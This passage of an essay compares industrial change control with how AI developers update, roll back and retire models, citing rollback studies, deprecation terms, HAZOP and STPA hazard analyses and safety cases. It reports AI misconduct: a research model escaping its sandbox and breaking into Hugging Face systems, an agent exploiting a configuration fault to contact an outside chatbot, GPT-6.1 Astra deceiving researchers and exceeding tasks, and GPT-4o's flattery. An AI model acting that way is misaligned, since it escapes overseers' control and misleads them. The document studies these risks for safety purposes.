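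A faulty update is easier to repair when all users share the same deployed model. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update from all its users in about a day, and they didn't have to do anything. A manufacturer that discovered a faulty valve would have to find every plant that had installed one.

### OpenAI's gates between stages

OpenAI has since made its stages more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's path from research to staff use and then to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

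During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they do. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An incident two months earlier shows why the speed matters. A summary of the safeguards, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how a research agent found a configuration fault on 20 September and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

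Before staff can use a model in their daily work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors could detect it misbehaving. Some of these tests replay records of employees' past programming sessions. Staff then use the model, which has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. By a plant's standards this is an odd place to start, because a refinery would try new software on its least important furnace, while OpenAI lets the new model into the systems it uses to build and run all its others. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards this step as a large change in risk and monitors all internal use of frontier models.

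Public release requires further safety tests and a review of the alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI gives some capabilities only to vetted customers, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. A plant runs one unit first as a temporary step, but a developer may reasonably keep this kind of restriction for as long as the capability is dangerous.

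Some evidence suggests that the staff stage catches faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The trial exposed kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI found that versions of the model that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use, which suggests that the tests measured traits that matter for safety in practice.

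OpenAI also held back an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was more persistent at completing tasks than its predecessor, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

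Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, the company gave up a planned launch because of behaviour it had seen in its own tests. In April 2025, it had gone ahead with a launch despite its testers' doubts.

The gates have two weaknesses as change control. First, OpenAI decides what counts as passing. An internal advisory group may check the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but the company has not described an outside body with the power to refuse. Second, OpenAI concedes that the evidence falls short of what other industries expect. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the goal of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and acknowledges that it is hard to make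 one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The other weakness is that the three stages cover the release of a new model, and it is less clear what they require when OpenAI retrains or adjusts one that is already public. GPT-4o, for example, had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI released the sycophantic update.

### How reliably a system can go back

OpenAI's account covers one successful rollback. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested the practice repeatedly on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They produced new versions of the arm's skills, some deliberately faulty, and compared never upgrading, installing every new version immediately, and putting each version through staged checks.

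In the staged process, software compared the new version's inputs, permissions, behaviour and recovery options with those of the old one. It then ran the new version in isolation and in shadow mode. After activation, it kept monitoring the arm and could restore the old version.

The first comparison blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 sound ones. Shadow mode caught 40 per cent of the regressions that the checks found before activation. Some versions, for instance, retried a movement too often, but only with live timing.

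The researchers then ran six rounds of upgrades, repeating the experiment 15 times. By the final round, the rate of unsafe activations averaged 60 per cent with immediate installation and zero with staging. The arm completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks with immediate installation, 67.4 per cent with staging and 65.5 per cent with no upgrades. Qin and colleagues consider staging's reduction in task success modest. But immediate installation gained 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading and staging gained only 1.9, so staging gave up about three-quarters of the improvement. The results varied enough between runs that chance could explain the gap in task success.

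Rollback was less dependable than the checks. The researchers disturbed the upgraded arm with noisy sensors, delayed movements and unfamiliar object positions. The system returned to a safe working state in only about 80 per cent of attempts, even though its designers had built it for rollback. The researchers calculated that the success rate would fall to 58 per cent if nobody checked the recovery options before activation. This supports the plants' practice of defining how to reverse a change before making it. The percentages probably would not carry over to a chatbot, because the researchers chose both the faults and the checks, and ran everything in simulation.

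Rolling back a robot arm's software is harder than rolling back a program that only answers questions, because the arm may be holding something when the fault appears. AI models with memory and tools are becoming more like the arm. If a faulty version sends emails or saves distorted notes about a user, restoring the old weights will not recall the emails or correct the notes. A rollback plan for such a system should specify what happens to everything the faulty version wrote.

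### Why a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model

Many of the obstacles to rollback are unrelated to engineering. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several that a developer may face when it needs to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Shutting the model down may break applications that deployers have built on it, which in some industries could lead to deaths. The developer may also lose money and reputation, face legal claims and lose customers to a less careful competitor. These risks give the developer a reason to wait for more evidence while the harm continues.

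Rolling back a model gets harder the longer it has been deployed. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone depended on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback was similarly easy in this respect, because people had been using the previous version only days earlier. After a year, deployers would have adapted their products to the faulty version, and some users might have grown attached to it.

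Rolling back to the previous version removes faults that the update introduced, but not any weakness that both versions share, such as a newly discovered way around their safeguards. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues include removing earlier versions among the measures that a developer should be able to take.

They also describe measures short of a shutdown. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable a capability or prohibit certain uses. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. The model's weights never change here, so a developer that had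 prepared to roll back only weights would have had no plan for this incident.

The approved list works because the company drew it up before the emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to also decide in advance what should trigger a restriction, who can order it and what customers will use in the meantime. They recommend that developers' contracts include the right to impose restrictions. A hospital that has agreed to such a term knows that it needs a fallback, and can test one before it loses access to the model.

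## Consent of those who depend on the model

OpenAI chose when to release the GPT-4o update and when to withdraw it, and ChatGPT users had no say in either decision. In industrial plants, the vendor writes and tests new software, but the plant operator decides whether and when to run it.

### The plant operator's choice

Suppose a waterworks doses chlorine with a controller that sometimes misreads a sensor. The vendor writes new software to fix the fault. It then qualifies the change, which means it tests the software on the controllers that will run it and states which other equipment it works with. After that, the vendor offers the software to customers.

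The waterworks may install the software at the next planned outage, wait until the summer peak has passed, or do without it. The vendor knows the controller best, but only the waterworks knows that its staff correct for the misreading by hand every morning and would get the dose wrong if the fault were fixed without their knowledge. The waterworks is also the one that must warn the town and answer to the regulator if the water is unsafe.

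A water plant's choice about whether to update its control software has limits, since a regulator can order a repair and a vendor can stop supporting old software. But the old controller still doses chlorine after support ends, whereas every request to a hosted AI model fails once the developer shuts it down.

### Four meanings of consent

People who want consent for AI updates may be asking for any of four things:

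- notice, which means learning about a change in time to prepare for it;
- the right to postpone, which means keeping the old version until a more convenient date;
- the right to refuse, which means keeping the old version for as long as one likes;
- the right to test first, which means trying the new version while the old one still does the work.

A plant operator normally has all four, and some are of little use without the others. Two weeks' notice does not help a deployer whose tests take a month, and a right to test is useless if the old version becomes unavailable the day the new one is released.

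ChatGPT users mostly get notice of changes, sometimes only as the changes happen. OpenAI announced the May 2026 change to GPT-5.5 Instant in its release notes as it made the change. The update also removed canvas, a separate window for editing text and code, although paying users could keep it for a limited time by choosing an older model.

Organisations get more say over when they switch models. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education workspaces receive the newest models automatically but can postpone the switch by turning on selected older ones for a limited transition period.

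Deployers do not always pass on the rights they have. GitHub gave users of Copilot, its programming assistant, 25 days' notice before it removed GPT-4.1 on 1 June (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026), although OpenAI's API will offer the model until January 2027.

### How long a deployer can keep one version

Deployers who call a snapshot through an API have the clearest rights. The table lists the terms that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

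| Provider and type of model | Published term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months' notice | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months' notice | gpt-image-2: notice on 10 November 2026, shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks' notice | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: notice on 5 November 2026, shutdown on 1 February 2027 |
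| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days' notice | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
| Google, stable Gemini models | A date before which the model will not retire | Gemini 2.5 Pro: released in June 2025, not before 16 October 2026 |
| Microsoft, generally available on Azure | Retirement date 18 months after launch, closed to new customers after 12 | GPT-4.1: version of April 2025, retirement in October 2026 |

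Anthropic also publishes a "not sooner than" retirement date for each active model. A deployer that adopted Claude Fable 5.2 on its release in November 2026 knew it could keep the model for at least a year.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. Both models appear to be generally available, so three months' notice seems to fall short of OpenAI's own six-month minimum. The terms allow a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason in the notice.

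The host matters too. Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the Azure retirement date for the same GPT-4.1 snapshot, three months before OpenAI's shutdown.

All these periods are short by a plant's standards. The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 will have lasted 16 months. At that rate, a plant that built it into equipment with a ten-year life would have to replace the model about seven times. Nobody in the table offers an open-ended right to refuse. OpenAI comes closest, because some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

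### A cloud host's three settings

For each standard deployment of a model on Azure, Microsoft lets the customer choose what happens when a new version appears. The deployment can:

1. move to the new version as soon as it becomes the default;
2. stay on the current version until that version retires, and then move;
3. never move automatically.

Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes the default version of an OpenAI model. Customers can test the new version in a separate deployment as soon as it is released. Customers who upgrade can switch back until the old version is retired. The second setting also lets them postpone the change.

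The third setting lets a deployer refuse the upgrade, but only by accepting an outage, because the deployment returns errors once the model retires. Some deployers should still want this setting. A clinic may prefer a tool that stops working to one that starts giving untested advice. Similarly, a furnace's fuel valve closes when the flame goes out.

The settings help only a deployer that prepares for the retirement date. Microsoft advises customers to give every application a named model owner, a documented upgrade policy and a tested fallback, all of which would be familiar to a plant engineer.

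Microsoft's model router, which picks a model for each request, has the opposite default. InfoQ (2026) reports that the router accepts changes to its pool of models as they arrive. Each response names the model that produced it, so a deployer can find out afterwards what changed. Google likewise offers aliases that move automatically to the latest stable Gemini model.

### How a better model can break a product

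Refusing an upgrade may seem irrational if the new model scores higher. But a higher average can hide what researchers call negative flips, tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. Chishti and colleagues take the term from work by Jessica Echterhoff and others in 2024. For a test of n tasks,

new score − old score = (tasks fixed − tasks broken) / n

Suppose the old model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one passes 850. The update may have fixed 50 tasks and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 70. The score rises by five percentage points either way, but in the second case the negative flip rate is 7 per cent.

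Breaking a task usually harms a deployer more than fixing one helps. The deployer's engineers have already worked around the old model's failures, perhaps by sending those tasks to a person. But nobody checks the 70 newly broken tasks any more, because the old model got them right.

Flips also occur by chance. If a model passes a task 90 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of paired runs (0.9 × 0.1) will have a pass followed by a failure. A deployer should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often its results flip before comparing it with the new one. If 6 per cent of results flip between two runs of the old version and 7 per cent flip between the old version and the new one, the update has probably broken little.

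The developer cannot do this counting for its customers because it does not have their tasks or know all of their obligations. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) draws on experience with software for clinical research and warns that if a provider's new version significantly shifts the behaviour of a regulated product, the company behind the product may have to reassess it or even notify a regulator.

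### Contracts, categories and gates

Chishti and colleagues describe how a deployer could use a right to test. The deployer first writes a production contract, a set of measurable rules for what the model must do in its product. It then groups its test prompts into risk categories and scores each category separately, so that an improvement in one cannot hide a decline in another. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds back the update for review if any category falls short.

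In the researchers' example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, produce correctly formatted JSON (a format in which programs exchange data) every time and commit no security violations. A new model that did better on databases but formatted 2 per cent of its JSON incorrectly would fail. The deployer could then rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or use a fallback model, and test again.

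The gate can block an update only when the deployer controls the switch to the new version. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, the same tests can only detect damage after it has reached the product. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, therefore want deployers to run such tests continuously as well as at each release.

The researchers tried their method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts in three categories: authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON. They entered them by hand.

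Authentication and database functions mostly stayed the same between models, but structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, which could cause errors in a program expecting plain data. For a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. The newer models may have been right to do so, but a product that relied on the old behaviour would still have broken.

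The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but it cannot show how often updates break products. The researchers call it exploratory and chose their thresholds by intuition. Some of their comparisons were between small and large models rather than between versions of one model. Three to five runs per prompt are too few for a gate set at 95 per cent. A model that fails a prompt one time in five will pass five runs in a row 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on a prompt is below 5 per cent, a deployer needs 59 runs without a failure. For 25 prompts, that is 1,475 answers per version, which are easy to collect through an API but tedious to collect by hand.

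### What plant operators should demand of AI vendors

Some vendors now build AI into the control equipment they sell to plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises plant operators on how to handle this AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries.

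It urges plant operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain what the AI features do. Vendors should list the software components, say where the models run, and tell the plant if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The plant should ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and should control when AI features are on or off.

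The agencies give the most detail on the right to test first. They advise operators to test on equipment built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the running plant. Operators should also set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies are stricter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

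The guidance is voluntary, and its list of demands does not include advance notice of a model update or the right to keep the previous version. A plant can refuse, in a sense, by turning off a feature, but it then loses the tool. Running the model on site would provide much of the missing protection if the contract also barred the vendor from changing the model remotely.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

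When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had none of the four rights. Many protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls over tone. If this account is right, the protest delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months and also improved its replacement.

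On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The #keep4o movement, which campaigned to save the model, accused the company of breaking its promise, and its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". In OpenAI's defence, people had reason to expect after the first removal that the model would not last, though they could not have known the date.

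How long people could keep GPT-4o depended on which product they used. Business and education customers could keep it in custom GPTs, chatbots they had configured themselves, until 3 April (64 days after the announcement), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers kept the model for most of another year. Individual subscribers had the least time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some of them had grown attached to GPT-4o.

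OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of hundreds of millions of daily users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. If the figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it also understates GPT-4o's popularity among subscribers, because free users could not choose the model.

### When users prefer a harmful version

GPT-4o is also the best argument against letting users refuse an update. The model was known for flattery, and in an August 2025 statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. According to VentureBeat, one critic saw the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of the problem, because the model had shaped its users' behaviour in ways that hindered its retirement.

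The argument that attachment to a model proves harm goes too far, because it leaves users no way to show that they simply like the model. But their preference doesn't prove that the model is good for them either, as the thumbs-up ratings of April 2025 showed. A waterworks can refuse new software because it measures its water and can see whether the old software still works, but someone whom a chatbot is drawing into a delusion has no similar way to check what the chatbot is doing to them.

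The developer should be able to overrule users when tests show that the old version harms them more often than the new one, and it should publish those tests. OpenAI's retirement announcement cited low usage and better replacements, and did not mention danger. Even when a withdrawal is justified, the developer should give notice if the danger allows it. Willison points out that people who already rely on a model for life advice could suffer if that help disappears without warning.

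### People who never consent

An update can also affect people who use neither the model nor any product built on it. A user who keeps a version with weak safeguards against biological weapons accepts a risk on behalf of everyone such a weapon might harm. A clinic that keeps an old model exposes its patients to faults they have not agreed to accept.

Plants have the same problem, and the operator's consent does not solve it. People living near a refinery have no say in decisions about its valves. Safety law protects them by limiting what the operator may choose, and an operator cannot keep a dangerous component simply by citing its right to refuse a change. AI deployers need a similar limit. A deployer could reasonably decline a new writing style, which mainly affects its own product, but it should not be able to decline a safeguard that protects outsiders. "The cost of waiting" considers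 urgent fixes that a developer imposes on everyone.

### The cost of many versions

A right to refuse updates would require developers to run old models for years. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the work each extra model adds, including customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring. Each old version also needs protection against newly discovered attacks.

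Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. In early December 2026, it listed 16 active models and two awaiting retirement, so it can serve many versions at once. But it had added about 15 models to the list that year. At that rate, if it served each model for ten years, the lifespan of plant equipment, it would eventually have about 150 in service.

This is a good reason to reject a free and permanent right to refuse, but a much weaker reason to reject a longer right to postpone, which a developer could sell. OpenAI has offered dedicated capacity, which suggests that a hospital that needs three years on one version could pay for the servers. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again someday. Preserved weights do not help a deployer during a migration, but they would let a developer bring a retired model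 back.

### Where the plant model fits

The plant operator gets to decide on a change because it knows the process, can test the change and is responsible for the result. The same is true of a deployer that uses a model for a defined task. A company that uses a model to read invoices can collect a thousand old ones, count the negative flips (invoices the old version read correctly and the new one misreads) and decide whether to accept the update. It should have notice, time to test and a right to postpone the update for longer than its tests take. Microsoft's second setting provides this if the old and new versions overlap for long enough. Sixty days may be enough for the invoices but not for a medical product that also needs a new regulatory assessment.

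A plant operator that uses AI in or near its control systems has the strongest claim to a right to refuse model updates, because an update could cause physical harm and the plant already has a procedure for reviewing changes. In practice, the operator can secure that right only by running the model on its own machines under a suitable contract.

Industrial change control is a poor fit for individual ChatGPT users, who have no test set and may not notice a gradual change. Information and time would still help them. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o*, asked for notice inside the app, optional access to older models and an explanation of how safety training affects the model's tone. OpenAI could provide the notice and the explanation without keeping any old models in service.

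## Hazard review before an update

A deployer can test an update on its own work, such as invoices, but it cannot see how the developer made the update or what else the update might do. Only the developer can search for hazards before releasing the new version. Process plants have an established method for this search, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which works best when reviewers can see the whole design laid out in front of them.

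### How a HAZOP works

HAZOP starts from the idea that dangerous events come from deviations from the designers' intentions, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. A team with varied expertise goes through the design and imagines the deviations one by one. The international standard IEC 61882 describes the procedure:

1. Divide the design into parts small enough to discuss, such as one pipe and its pump, and write down what each part should do.
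2. List the quantities that matter in each part, such as flow, temperature and pressure.
3. Combine each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". "More" and "flow" give "more flow".
4. For each combination that makes sense, record a possible cause, the consequence, the existing safeguards and any action that somebody must take.

The guide words lead the team to consider failures that nobody was worried about, but they also multiply the work. A design with 20 parts, five quantities in each and seven guide words gives 700 combinations, though the team can dismiss many of them immediately. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds that success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how well the team members work together.

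Suppose a waterworks treats drinking water with hypochlorite, a solution much like strong household bleach. The main normally carries a million litres of water an hour, and each litre needs 1 milligram of chlorine, so the dosing pump should deliver 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour. On hot days demand more than doubles, and the pump cannot keep up because it delivers at most 2 kilograms an hour. The waterworks wants to replace it with one that can deliver 6 kilograms an hour.

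| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Power failure | Untreated water reaches the town | Low-chlorine alarm | Test the alarm before start-up |
| More flow | Controller sticks at full speed | 6 milligrams per litre in the main | High-chlorine alarm, but nothing stops the pump | Fit an automatic cut-off |
| Less flow | New pump is inaccurate at low speed | Weak disinfection at night | Daily sample at noon | Ask the supplier for the lowest accurate speed and sample at night |
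| Reverse flow | Pump stops while the main is under pressure | Water runs back into the tank | Non-return valve | Check that the valve suits the new pump |
| Other than hypochlorite | Driver fills the tank with acid | Toxic chlorine gas | Hose couplings that fit only one chemical | None, because the new pump does not affect this |

The "more flow" row is the most useful. At normal demand, the old pump could not raise the dose above 2 milligrams per litre, so its small size protected the town, although nobody had recorded it as a safeguard. The team divides 6 kilograms by a million litres to find the new maximum, 6 milligrams per litre.

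The automatic cut-off would be a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and switches or valves that brings a process to a safe state without human help. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems, a plant must analyse how a modification could affect safety before making it. If it could, the plant returns to the earliest design stage that the modification affects and repeats the work from there. Suppose the cut-off stops the pump at 3 milligrams per litre, and control-room staff want to raise the limit to 4 because of false alarms. An engineer could change the number in a minute, but the team would first have to reopen the hazard analysis that led to 3.

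The standard also grades these systems by reliability. At safety integrity level 2, a system's failure rate must be below one in 100 of the cases where the process needs it to act. A developer that wants to loosen a classifier could reopen the analysis behind the old threshold, but it would struggle to state a reliability level because a classifier's failure rate depends on how inventive its attackers are.

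### The same table for an AI update

Suppose a developer wants to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that train its chatbot. The design intention is for ratings to make helpful answers more likely. The review covers the path from a user's rating to the model's reward, and the table needs an extra column.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action | What the team must guess |
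|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | Most users never press a button | The model suits the people who do | Paid testers | Survey users who don't rate answers | How the model's answers affect people who never respond |
| More influence | Ratings outweigh the signal for correct answers | The model agrees with users who are wrong | Accuracy tests | Train versions with different weights and give each the same bad plans | The weight at which agreement does harm |
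| Less influence | Ratings count for too little | No improvement | A/B test | None | Nothing important |
| Reverse effect | Users mark down correct but unwelcome answers | The model avoids giving bad news | Expert review | Have experts re-rate a sample | Little, if the sample is good |
| Other than helpfulness | Users reward charm or flattery | The model becomes charming instead of useful | General personality tests | List such traits and test for each | Which traits belong on the list |
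| Something as well as helpfulness | Training changes behaviour in unrelated subjects | Unknown | General safety tests | Compare both versions on many subjects | Which subjects to test, and for what |

In the waterworks table, the consequences can be worked out from the causes using arithmetic, chemistry or a supplier's data sheet. The AI team can also describe most of its causes precisely, because its own engineers set the weight of each reward signal. But no formula predicts how much flattery a particular weight will produce.

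The developer can replace some of the guesses with experiments by training three versions and comparing them, whereas the waterworks cannot test an overdose on a town. But the developer can only test for traits that someone has thought of. The last row has no consequence to test for, but is included because of the research on emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's staff knew about the risk of flattery before the GPT-4o update, so they did not need a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to discover it. A HAZOP might still have helped by requiring someone to write down a test for flattery and take responsibility for running it.

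*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) identifies two obstacles to using HAZOP on systems that contain machine learning. Analysts cannot easily divide such systems into parts in the usual way, and nobody has shown that the usual guide words are adequate for them. The paper proposes describing the system at several levels and applying HAZOP separately to each. This should work fairly well for a deployed AI system's recognisable parts, such as a classifier, a router and a system prompt, but it helps much less with the weights.

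### Looking for unsafe decisions

In Krebs's account of the Hatch shutdown, no component was broken. A team that checked each computer for faults could easily have missed the link between the two networks.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a dangerous state in some circumstances. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command to restore a chatbot's previous version, these might be:

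- nobody gives the command, although the update is harming people;
- somebody gives it when the previous version has a serious security hole;
- somebody gives it too late, after the faulty version has sent thousands of emails;
- somebody cancels it too soon and returns users to an update that nobody has repaired.

In the last stage, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. For example, staff might leave a harmful update in place because the only feedback they see is users' ratings, which have gone up. The software is working correctly, but the staff have a false picture of what it is doing. Replacing a component would not help, so the remedy is to give them better feedback.

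STPA suits much of a developer's work better than HAZOP because its analysts can find out what they need without understanding the model's weights. They need to know who can change the model, who can stop it and what those people can see.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three kinds of AI: a linear model that would warn doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that would set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the basic steps carried over but needed adapting. For example, the infection warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. A change in hospital policy could therefore create a hazard even if the software stayed the same.

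Rismani and colleagues also found a type of failure that conventional STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. Management of change addresses a similar problem.

Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI and compared the results with a published sketch of a safety argument. The analysis identified human, organisational, operational and technical causes of failure that the argument would need to address. This is modest evidence for STPA, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

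In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the most relevant study for updates, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how a frontier developer might lose control of an AI agent that writes code inside the company. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they reconstructed those of a typical company from safety frameworks, model reports, laws and research. They did not use HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intention. Instead, they combined STPA with two related methods.

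System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks a written plan of control for gaps. It produced about 50 items. The public documents describe a power to pause or restrict an agent without naming anyone who holds it. They name a controller who can expand a deployment but none who can reduce one. Companies may well have such people and not mention them, but an outsider cannot check.

The STPA highlighted the risk of stop commands arriving too late. Staff may recognise the danger promptly but be delayed by the company's decision procedure, or an alert may wait in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues published the analysis in June 2026, three months before OpenAI took hours to stop a research agent that its monitors had flagged within minutes.

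The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is for finding accidents that arise from normal variation in everyday work. Its most important finding for change control is that upgrading the agent's model makes its monitors less reliable, because they are still set for the old model's behaviour. A hazard review should therefore include the parts of the deployed system that the update doesn't change.

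Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower decline. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. Reviewing the changes one at a time would probably miss this.

All of these findings are possibilities that the researchers derived from documents, and they did not confirm that any occurs in practice. They note that different analysts would probably produce different lists. They also used language models to suggest candidate failures, which may have skewed the selection.

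Mylius expects language models to take over more of the hazard analysis because STPA breaks it into small, traceable steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves. The hazards include unknowingly mixing documents from different model versions and using governing rules that changed between runs. A developer that uses a model to help review updates should freeze that model too, because otherwise this month's review may not be comparable with last month's.

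Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of a service, so it provides little evidence about preventing harm to people. The trial does suggest that a company could try the method without a large new department.

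### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A hazard review lists things that could go wrong. Somebody then has to argue that the developer has dealt with them well enough. In aviation and nuclear power, companies do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety case as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

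A safety case has a main claim at the top, smaller claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use. An update can undermine each of them:

| Argument that the system will not cause a catastrophe | How an update could undermine it |
|---|---|
| It is incapable of causing one | Retraining or a new tool adds the missing ability |
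| Control measures would prevent one | The safeguards suit the old version |
| It is capable but trustworthy | Retraining changes how it behaves |
| Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers are models that have changed too |

Mylius proposes building the safety case from an STPA, so that each claim traces back to a particular command and the ways that command could be unsafe. When the developer changes something, a reviewer can see which claims depended on it. The safety case would serve the same purpose as a plant's safety information and, like that information, would become less reliable if nobody kept it current.

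OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier AI training on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability adds its own complexity. OpenAI was in effect admitting that it cannot rely on its knowledge of models the way an aircraft maker can reuse much of what it knows about wings on the next aircraft.

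The rules are nevertheless fairly specific. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, the safety case must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs immediately if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

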